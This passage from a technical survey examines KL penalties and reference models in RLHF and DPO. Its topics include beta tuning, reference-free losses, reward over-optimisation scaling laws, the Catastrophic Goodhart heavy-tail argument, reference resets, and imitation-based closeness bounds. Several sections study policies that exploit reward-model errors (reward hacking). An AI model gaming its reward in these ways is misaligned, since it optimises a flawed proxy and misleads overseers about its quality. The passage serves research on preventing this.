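To see what goes wrong at small β, Liu and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that the trained and reference models gave to each token, averaged over the validation set. Training lowered the log-probabilities of most tokens slightly and of a few drastically, and a smaller β produced more of the drastic drops. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which closes a response, fell furthest, and it fell further as β got smaller. A model that rarely produces this token keeps writing, and outputs did generally become longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a preference for length, which can also come from reward models and from the preference data.

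A KL penalty allows this because it applies to whole responses, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ rises little when the policy takes probability away from a token. Suppose the reference model would end the response at some point with a probability of 20%, and the policy never ends there but keeps the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion. The divergence at that point is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22 nats. At β = 0.01, that reduces the reward by 0.002 points. The log-probability of the removed token can fall by 10 nats, a factor of 22,000 in probability, without noticeably increasing the penalty. DPO doesn't measure this divergence on the policy's own outputs, because it trains only on the stored pairs.

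The sweep covers only models of up to seven billion parameters, and no human rated the outputs, which limits how far its results generalise. GPT-4 supplied both the ratings behind the training pairs and the verdicts in the evaluation, so the best β here is the one that best fits GPT-4's preferences. Noisier human comparisons might require a stronger penalty.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that using a single β for every pair may be part of the problem. For each pair, their method, ε-DPO, estimates how clearly policies trained at a slightly lower or higher β would separate the two responses. It approximates these policies with weighted combinations of the current policy's logits and the reference model's logits, so they don't have to be trained. If the separation improves as β falls, the pair gets β/(1+ε), and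 if it improves as β rises, the pair gets β/(1−ε). The average β over the batch becomes the baseline for the next step. When trained on UltraFeedback, ε-DPO outperformed most other variants of DPO on chatbot benchmarks, again with model judges.

### Training without a reference model

Liu and colleagues also removed the reference model from the DPO loss and left the rest alone. The implicit reward becomes $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the derivation from the previous section then leads to a different objective, the expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy. This is the same as using a reference model that considers every possible response equally likely. A third version kept a reference distribution but made it ignore the prompt, by using the SFT model's probability for the response alone. Each row for mistral-7b uses its own best β:

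| Training objective | Best β | Score | Ranking accuracy | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference model | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744 |
| Reference ignores the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

The model trained without a reference improved on the SFT model, but its responses were twice as long as DPO's and scored more than three points lower. It needed a β of 100, probably because higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. At that value, a gap of 0.01 nats between the two responses counts as a full point of reward, so the loss stops changing the policy almost as soon as the policy ranks them correctly. Training without a reference also gave the end-of-sequence token more extreme probabilities, but distinguished less between preferred and rejected responses in doing so.

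Methods designed to work without a reference model add some other restraint. *SimPO*, by Meng, Xia and Chen, uses the average log-probability per token, and adds a target margin γ that the preferred response has to clear:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l) - \gamma\big)\big]$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, each divided by that response's number of tokens. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50, the rejected response has the higher total by 30 nats, but the preferred one has the higher average, −0.8 against −1.0. With β = 10 and γ = 1, the scaled difference is 2, subtracting the margin leaves 1, and the loss is 0.31. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that this reward is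 meant to rank responses in the same order as the model's own likelihood when it generates text, which DPO's reward often fails to do.

This β no longer weights a KL penalty. The loss doesn't refer to the original model, so only the starting weights and the amount of training keep the policy near it. *SimPO* (2024) reports that β = 10 worked better in some settings. Because the loss divides by length, one nat then counts for 0.1 in a 100-token response and 0.025 in a 400-token response, much closer to DPO's β of 0.01 than 10 is.

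In *ORPO* (2024), by Hong, Lee and Thorne, supervised fine-tuning takes the place of the penalty. The method merges the two stages and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_w + \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)\right]$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric mean token probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term keeps teaching the model to produce the preferred response. The second compares odds instead of probabilities, because a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected response too hard in a model that hasn't yet adapted to the task. With $p_w$ at 0.5, for example, a one-point gap in log-odds puts $p_l$ at 0.27, while a one-point gap in log-probability puts it at 0.18.

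Whether these methods outperform DPO depends heavily on whether DPO's β was tuned. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2 in a setting comparable to that of Liu and colleagues. This is higher than the 13.42 scored by the published Zephyr model, which used DPO at β = 0.1, but lower than the 16.25 that DPO reached at β = 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using preference pairs that a reward model had chosen from the model's own responses. After one pass over the data, the length-controlled win rates were 48.0% for SimPO, 38.0% for DPO and 22.9% for ORPO. ORPO did no better than the model before training, perhaps because it was designed to include supervised fine-tuning and the model had already been through that. After three passes and further tuning, the gap between SimPO and DPO narrowed, with SimPO at 48.4% and DPO at 43.7%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge,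 they were almost level at 60.9% and 60.1%.

The same study gives a reason to keep some of the reference model. Zhao and colleagues point out that SimPO's margin γ acts like an imaginary reference that always favours the preferred response by the same amount per token. When they mixed this with the real SFT reference, an intermediate mixture did better than either one alone, raising length-normalised DPO from 44.3% to 47.5%. In their full method, however, removing the mixture lowered the score by about one point with GPT-4 as the judge and raised it by 0.7 points with Llama-3-70B, so the benefit is small at best.

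### Reward over-optimisation

The classic evidence on drifting too far from the reference comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring a decline in quality would have taken far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

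The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, the distance from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each proxy. Setting the derivative to zero places the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$. The curve is quite flat there. At half the peak's KL divergence the policy already has 95% of the maximum gain, at twice the peak's KL it still has 92%, and only at about 7.4 times does it lose the whole gain. A moderate error in the stopping point is therefore cheap, if the fitted curve holds.

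Larger proxy models and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score rose less for a 6-billion-parameter policy than for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

KL divergence from the reference model doesn't by itself measure how much optimisation has taken place. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, or only about 10 nats for 60,000 responses. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence to reach both the gains and the decline, so a limit in nats found with one method is no guide to the right limit for another.

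DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO-style methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. Adding a length correction to the objective changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

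How should the budget grow with the amount of preference data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as picking one response from many whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of $N$ such draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average, and picking it costs roughly $\ln N$ nats. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contains no information about the rest. The expected gain is therefore at most

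$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Beyond about $\ln(pM)$ nats, a larger budget only adds exposure to the proxy's errors. With $p$ = 1%, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the useful budget from 6.4 to 8.7 nats and the ceiling on the gain by 17%.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to four billion parameters. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward grew roughly as predicted, even when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, but distinguish less well between $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$, which fitted the smallest proxy's results almost equally well ($R^2$ of 0.992 and 0.990). Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from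 a fixed model and trained no policy, so the budgets don't transfer to PPO.

### Does a penalty do more than early stopping?

If the gold score depends only on how far the policy has moved, stopping training sooner could replace the penalty. Gao and colleagues tested this by training with penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, so it acted like early stopping.

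The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the reference, as expected in theory, since the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance. But the gold reward at that distance stayed the same, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

This result comes from a single setup, and they warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits each update relative to a recent copy of the policy, which slows the drift from the original model even when β = 0. Early stopping also requires knowing when to stop. In the synthetic setup, the gold model's scores show this at every checkpoint, but a real project would have to pay for human ratings.

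### When a small divergence gives no protection

The case for a KL penalty depends on the assumption that a policy close to the reference can't exploit the reward model much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption fails under certain conditions. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error.

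The crucial premise is that the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed on the reference model's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that enormous values are rare but not extremely rare. The policy can then move a little probability, $c/t$, to responses with a reward above $t$. This raises the average reward by about $c$ or more, however large $t$ is. The KL cost is roughly

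$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

The table shows how far the model must move from its reference to gain at least about 10 points, first for a heavy tail with $P(U>t) = t^{-3}$ and then for a light one with $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$.

| Reward threshold $t$ | Probability moved there | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.67 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.94 nats |
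| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.00 nats |

The penalty for moving away from the reference shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail but not with the light one. The argument also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text and a policy can produce any distribution over texts token by token.

The other premise is that the true value $V$ is light-tailed. A policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model must then have almost the same average $V$. Together, the two premises imply that at any positive β, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a negligible penalty with almost no improvement in average $V$.

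Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say this depends on the dynamics of reinforcement learning. They consider the failure more likely when a controller holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as in some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, because the policy can then gain reward only by using the same divergence more efficiently.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat looked approximately normal, hence light-tailed, though a test with random tokens was ambiguous. A search for adversarial text found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best example 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference model and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out more exploitable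 ones.

By contrast, another theorem shows that if $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the true value grows without bound as β approaches zero. Gao and colleagues saw it fall instead. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption failed, because the responses that a reward model overrates most may also be bad in ways that people notice. Light tails alone therefore don't make a weak penalty safe.

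The heavy-tail argument does not apply to a bounded reward. For a score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can raise the average reward by at most 0.1. The bound limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the score, but it does not prevent those errors.

### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

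Reported values of β differ by type of reward. With human comparisons, InstructGPT used 0.02, and DPO projects commonly started from 0.1. Li and colleagues list recipes for verifiable rewards with values from 0 to 0.04. DAPO, a 2025 algorithm for training reasoning models, has no KL penalty.

One reason to drop the penalty is that a program checking a mathematical answer doesn't become less accurate when the policy moves away from the SFT model. The main argument for the penalty, that a learned reward is valid only near its training data, is therefore much weaker here. Dropping the reference model also saves the memory it occupies and the computation of scoring every rollout with it.

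Length matters too. In principle, being right is cheap. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, a policy that gives only those correct responses, in the same proportions, is $\ln 10$ or 2.3 nats away, which costs 0.09 points at β = 0.04 for a gain of 0.9. But reasoning models write thousands of tokens. An average drift of 0.01 nats per token over 10,000 tokens adds up to 100 nats, and at β = 0.04 that costs 4 points when the largest possible reward is 1. (Averaging the penalty over tokens instead of summing it makes the same β far weaker, another reason not to compare published values directly.)

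The argument for keeping a penalty is that a checker tests only the answer, not whether the text around it stays readable or whether the policy keeps the original model's range of solutions. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two tasks, general dialogue scored by a reward model and programming problems scored by compiling the code and running tests. The results were similar on both. With a fixed KL penalty, the reward and the distance from the reference both levelled off early. Without one, the reward rose at first, then suddenly dropped while the KL divergence shot up. So a verifiable reward didn't prevent collapse, at least in a small model under PPO.

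One alternative uses the reference model to make minimal corrections to the policy's responses. The policy learns from a corrected version if it scores higher than the original. When nothing needs correcting, the constraint almost disappears. In a separate test on code with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding this method to DAPO improved the average score on four benchmarks by about 31% in relative terms.

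On the programming task, a higher reward means that more code passes its tests. The gain reported on the dialogue task is in the reward model score that the policy was trained to maximise. With the editor in place, that score and the KL divergence rose together throughout training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score also rose with the KL divergence while the gold score was falling.

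## Which model to use as the reference

The usual reference is a frozen copy of the SFT model, which preference training is meant to improve. But the formula for the optimal policy holds for any reference, so a researcher could use a stronger model, a recent copy of the policy, or several models together. Since the optimal policy multiplies the reference's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, changing the reference changes the optimal policy, even if the reward and β stay the same.

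### A stronger model

Liu and colleagues repeated their DPO training of mistral-7b and tulu-2-7b with two stronger references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Training still started from the two SFT models. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| β | mistral-7b, Mistral reference | tulu-2-7b, Mistral reference | mistral-7b, Llama reference | tulu-2-7b, Llama reference |
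|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.74 | 7.61 | 13.29 | 9.79 |
| 1 | 20.25 | 7.85 | 9.59 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 19.58 | degenerate | 10.99 | 10.31 |
| 0.01 | 17.18 | degenerate | 15.37 | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 15.34 | degenerate | 11.70 | 3.29 |
| Best with its own SFT model as reference | 16.25 | 10.46 | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Score of the stronger reference itself | 20.55 | 20.55 | 34.40 | 34.40 |

With the Mistral reference, mistral-7b scored four points higher than its best result with the usual reference, but tulu-2-7b stayed below the 8.50 it had scored before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to be compatible with the model being trained. Mistral-7b shares a base model with the Mistral reference, and tulu-2-7b comes from Llama 2, a relative of Llama 3. They proposed this possible explanation after seeing the results, and four combinations are too few to test it. Tulu-2-7b's gain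 of 0.71 points with the Llama reference is also no larger than the standard error of a single score on this benchmark.

The DPO loss shows what a foreign reference changes. Let $g_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the same gap for the reference. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}))$, and it pushes $g_\theta$ upwards with a force of

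$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(g_{\text{ref}} - g_\theta)\big)$$

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, their gaps are equal and every pair starts with the same force, β/2. With another model as the reference, the gaps differ from the first step. Suppose β = 1 and the policy favours the rejected response by 5 nats. If the reference favours the preferred response by 15 nats, the force stays near its maximum until $g_\theta$ comes close to 15. If the reference favours the rejected response by 25 nats, the force is about two billionths of its maximum, so the pair has almost no effect on training even though the policy ranks it wrongly. At β = 0.01, the force in these two cases starts at 55% and 45% of its maximum, so the choice of reference hardly matters at first.

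At a large β, DPO mostly trains the policy to copy the reference's gaps, much as distillation would. The mistral-7b results fit this. The two references lead to scores more than ten points apart at β = 1, but within two points at β = 0.01. With its own SFT model as the reference, a policy would barely change at β = 10, yet mistral-7b reached a score of 18.74 with the Mistral reference. The tulu-2-7b results fit less well, because at β = 0.01 the model degenerated with one reference but not the other.

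Mistral-7b also came close to its reference's score without passing it, so anyone who already has Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 could use that model instead. The method would be more valuable if it could transfer skill from a large model to a small one, but with the 70-billion-parameter reference, the best scores were 15.37 and 11.17 against the reference's 34.40. This pairing did show that the two models don't need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. DPO uses only the reference's total log-probability for each response, so it doesn't matter how the reference divides up the text.

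Liu and colleagues also used the best DPO checkpoint of mistral-7b, which scored 16.24, as a stronger reference for a second run that started again from the original SFT model. The best of five settings scored 16.75, and the other four scored between 14.80 and 15.20. A half-point gain in one setting out of five is weak evidence that using such a reference helps.

In both experiments with mistral-7b, though, the best β rose from 0.01 to 1. A policy trained with its own SFT model as the reference needs a small β to move away from that model's mistaken rankings. A reference that has already been through preference training presumably ranks fewer responses wrongly, so staying close to it does less harm.

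### Resetting the reference during training

Instead of starting again from the SFT model, training can continue from the improved policy and make a copy of it the new reference. TR-DPO, a variant of DPO, does this after a fixed number of updates. ProRL (2025) did it in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks whenever the reward stagnated, on the theory that the KL term had grown large enough to drown out the reward. (Elastic Resets, an earlier method, goes the other way and periodically pulls the policy itself back towards an average of its past weights.)

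On paper, a reset does nothing that a smaller β wouldn't do. Call the original reference $\pi_0$, and suppose that each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. Every round multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for the original reference at a weight of β/k. In the earlier three-response example, five rounds at β = 0.5 lead to the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1. B remains five times as likely as C, however many resets there are.

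The equivalence goes further than the endpoint. Substituting the formula for $\pi_{k-1}$ into the objective of round $k$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{k-1}) = k\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\right) + \text{constant}$$

So if the earlier rounds have converged, the gradient after a reset is $k$ times the gradient from training with the original reference and a reduced β. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel this constant factor. Any practical difference must therefore come from rounds that stop before reaching their optimum. In that case, a reset preserves all the changes to the policy so far, including those unrelated to the reward. If B has drifted to ten times the probability of C by the time of the reset, the original reference would pull the ratio back towards five, whereas the new one holds it at ten.

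The practical difference can be large. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested resets on the Reddit summarisation task. They used policies from two open model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and reset the reference every 200 steps. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a gold reward model replaced people, both in labelling the training comparisons and in judging the final summaries against those in the dataset. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary.

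| Model | SFT only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model raised GRPO scores by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models but didn't help the fourth. Resets made almost no difference in DPO.

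Two comparisons with Pythia 1B tested whether a smaller β could replace resetting the reference model. The first compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a run without resets at β = 0.06, which should reach the same optimum after about five rounds. At that point, the scores from the reward model used in training were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets. The second comparison kept the original reference and divided β by the round number to match the resets at each round. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

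Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gap to the sharpness of the reward maximum that training reaches. At a sharp maximum, a small change to the policy's weights lowers the reward a lot. They argue that a sharp maximum is more likely to be an error of the reward model, because a person's judgement shouldn't vary widely between nearly identical responses. In their runs, the gradient grew just after each reset, while the reward rose quickly, and shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the maximum became flatter and the reward model agreed better with the gold model on the policy's current summaries, so the next round began with a more accurate reward model. If they are right, continuing to train after the reward stops rising should help, and longer rounds did give better results, though they needed more compute. DPO has no separate reward model with sharp maxima to exploit,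 which may be why TR-DPO gained so little.

The proof behind this account assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, and a language model has neither. A more direct test is to replace the KL penalty with an explicit penalty on large gradients. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, this beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes, by 59.2% to 52.8% for the largest, with GPT-4.1 Nano as both labeller and judge. That supports the explanation, but it also suggests that resets are an indirect way to get the benefit.

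Resets did not clearly help on this broader task. They scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% at the three model sizes, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed reference. In three repeats of the whole pipeline with the 1.5B model, resets did worse than the fixed reference twice and better once, in the repeat with the most accurate reward model. The evidence for resets in preference training therefore comes mainly from one summarisation task with a synthetic judge.

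### A reference with narrow coverage

A reference may be fluent and accurate but still omit much of what a good model could say. Developers of small models often start with distillation, training the small model on a large model's outputs, and then run preference training on it. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for the opposite order. A distilled model keeps its teacher's common responses and loses rare ones, so it has low recall, meaning that it gives little probability to many responses that a broader distribution would produce. If preference training is meant to encourage one of the lost responses, the distilled model is a bad starting point and reference.

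They describe two obstacles. Training rarely samples the missing response, so the policy has little chance to learn that the response earns a high reward. And when the policy does move towards it, the KL penalty is large because the reference model gives that response a very low probability.

Sampling is a much larger obstacle than the KL penalty, as it was for the nearly absent answers discussed earlier. Suppose distillation lowers the probability of a good kind of response from 1% to 0.01%. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty for making such responses nearly certain rises from 0.23 to 0.46 points of reward, but finding the first one takes about a hundred times as many rollouts.

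Cha and Cho put more weight on the penalty. They point out that it becomes infinite as the reference probability approaches zero, and that DPO's gradient vanishes when the reference strongly favours the rejected response. Both statements hold only if the policy's probabilities stay fixed. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, its probability for the missing response is just as low, so the log-ratio is zero and every DPO pair has half the maximum gradient weight. The gradient can vanish with a foreign reference, as in the example of the 25-nat gap, or later in training, once the policy has moved far from its starting point.

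The first experiment replaces text with points on a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters, the broad model has six components, and the distilled model has three or four. The reward is highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. One pipeline distils the broad model before preference training and the other distils it afterwards, so both end with a model of the same size. Over 20 random seeds, training the broad model first generally led to higher rewards and put more of the final model's samples in the chosen cluster. This held for PPO, GRPO and two versions of DPO, and with all but one of these methods the results also varied less between seeds. Training longer in the distil-first pipeline did not close the gap.

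The second experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. The 1.7-billion-parameter version generated text from the prompt "The", and a 360-million-parameter model was trained on that text. A 135-million-parameter model was then trained on the 360-million-parameter model's outputs, sampled at a temperature of 0.95 to make them slightly less varied. With PPO, training the larger model before distilling it gave better reward, precision and recall. With DPO, it gave better reward and precision but slightly worse recall.

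Neither experiment isolates the effect of the reference, because the starting weights and the size of the model in training change along with it. A cleaner test would train the distilled model twice, once with itself as the reference and once with its broader teacher. The language experiment is also weak evidence about rare behaviour. Its reward came from another small model, distilled from the 360-million-parameter model at a temperature of 0.8, and was higher for text that was more probable under that small model. Sampling at 0.8 favours the teacher's most common text, so the experiment rewarded text that the larger model already produced often. The results support the advice to do preference training before distillation, at least for very small models and a noise-free reward, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the reference.

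### Several references at once

If one model's coverage is too narrow, a penalty can refer to several. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, solve the objective in which each reference $\pi_i$ has a weight $\alpha_i$ and the weights add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

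The step that makes this solvable is short. Each divergence is the average of $\log \pi - \log \pi_i$, so the weighted sum is the average of $\log \pi - \log \prod_i \pi_i^{\alpha_i}$. Apart from a constant, this is the divergence from a single combined reference:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \left(\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i}\right) e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The combined reference is a weighted geometric mean. An earlier paper on the problem had found only an approximate solution, which amounts to a harmonic mean. The choice of mean matters most where the references disagree. Here are two references with equal weights:

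| Response | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.351 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.499 | 0.375 | 0.657 | 0.782 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.294 | 0.213 |

The first reference gives A the highest probability, but the second almost never produces it, and the geometric mean cuts A to 5%. If either reference gave A a probability of zero, the combination would too. Adding models to this objective therefore restricts the policy to responses to which every model gives nonzero probability, so it is a poor way to fix a reference with low recall. Reversing the divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)$ turns the combined reference into the ordinary average, which keeps any response that at least one model supports.

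The geometric mean does help with a different inherited fault, because a second reference can partly correct an arbitrary preference in the first. It averages the references' log-odds. The odds of B to C are 5 to 1 in the first reference and about 1 to 1 in the second, so the combined odds are 2.2 to 1. Training keeps these odds when B and C earn the same reward.

Aminian and colleagues also bound how far a policy trained on an estimated reward falls short of the best one. With $n$ comparisons, the bound on the shortfall in the penalised objective shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the bound for the reversed divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The first bound contains a factor of $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the highest possible reward. This factor is nearly 500 million at $R = 5$, so the bound shows how the shortfall scales with $n$ but is too loose for working out how many comparisons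 to collect. The analysis also assumes that the compared responses are sampled from the combined reference. Sampling whole responses exactly from a geometric mean is hard, although scoring a response under one takes only a log-probability from each model.

### Building the reference into the policy

Mixing models one token at a time avoids the sampling problem. In Gan and Zhu (2026), in *LAPO*, the KL penalty disappears and the reference becomes part of the policy. At each token, the model samples from the softmax of

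$$z_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\, z_\theta + \alpha\, z_{\text{ref}}$$

where $z_\theta$ are the logits of the network in training and $z_{\text{ref}}$ those of a frozen SFT model. Averaging logits is the same as taking a geometric mean of the two next-token distributions. If the reference gives two tokens 90% and 10%, the trained network gives them 20% and 80%, and α = 0.5, the mixture gives them 60% and 40%. Both the rollouts and the GRPO ratios use the mixed distribution, and the updates change only $z_\theta$.

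A KL penalty reduces the reward when the model diverges from the reference. Logit averaging has no such penalty, but the network's logits have to outweigh the reference's. To make the second token ten times as likely as the first in the mixture, the network must itself make that token 900 times as likely. Nothing prevents this, so logit averaging slows the departure from the reference without limiting it. Gan and Zhu acknowledge that growing logits could eventually overwhelm the reference altogether.

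All the evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards for correct answers in the required format, not human preferences. LAPO outperformed GRPO with a KL penalty on all three sets of problems and at all three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct tested, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The reported gains were 7% to 15% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 2% to 5% on the other two sets. With 500 test problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so each of the smaller gains is close to noise.

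The comparison has other weaknesses. The baseline used only one β, 0.01, although a run with β = 0 also did worse than LAPO. More importantly, the baseline started from the SFT model, while LAPO's trainable network started from the original Instruct model and used the SFT model only through the mixture, so part of LAPO's advantage may come from better starting weights.

The SFT model, used as the reference, contributed better formatting. It followed the required answer format more often than the trained network in eight of the nine combinations, while the trained network gave more correct answers in eight of nine. In one example, the problem asked for the radius of a circle, and the correct answer was 5. The SFT model made an algebra mistake and put 6 in the answer box. The trained network derived 5 but never wrote it in the box, and the mixture derived 5 and put it in the box. When the Instruct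 model replaced the SFT model as the frozen component, performance during training on a set of school mathematics problems started much lower and never quite caught up.

Still, the mixture had the highest share of correct answers in only five of the nine combinations, and the trained network alone was best in the other four. The mixture also needs two networks to generate every token, unless a further round of distillation compresses them into one. An adaptive version adjusted α after every step, according to whether the mixture or the trained network solved more of 100 validation problems. This version performed about as well as a fixed α of 0.5.

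### Closeness to an imitation

Using the SFT model as a reference assumes that a policy close to it will behave acceptably. But the SFT model has only learned to imitate the people who wrote the demonstrations. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to an imitation of a trusted policy may not bound bad behaviour.

Suppose the demonstrators would never respond in some harmful way, but a model trained to imitate them gives such responses a probability of one in a thousand, because a finite set of examples can't rule them out. A policy that gives only these responses, in the same proportions as the imitation model, has an infinite KL divergence from the demonstrators but a divergence of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, from the imitation model. The summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues ended further than this from their reference,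 at 14 and 18 nats. At their β of 0.05, the penalty on the harmful policy would be about 0.35 points, which wouldn't prevent the harmful responses if the reward model mistakenly scored them half a point higher than the alternatives.

Longer responses don't necessarily raise the price. Imagine the imitation as a weighted mixture of hypotheses about how the demonstrators behave, $\pi_{\text{ref}} = \sum_h w_h\, p_h$. Because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is never smaller than $w_h\, p_h$, a policy that follows hypothesis $h$ exactly satisfies

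$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \ln\frac{1}{w_h}$$

With a weight of one in a thousand, the limit is again 6.9 nats, whether the response has ten tokens or ten thousand. The divergence comes mainly at the start, from text that makes the unlikely hypothesis look correct. After that, the imitation itself predicts more text of the same kind. The problem should be worst in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where there is little evidence to rule anything out.

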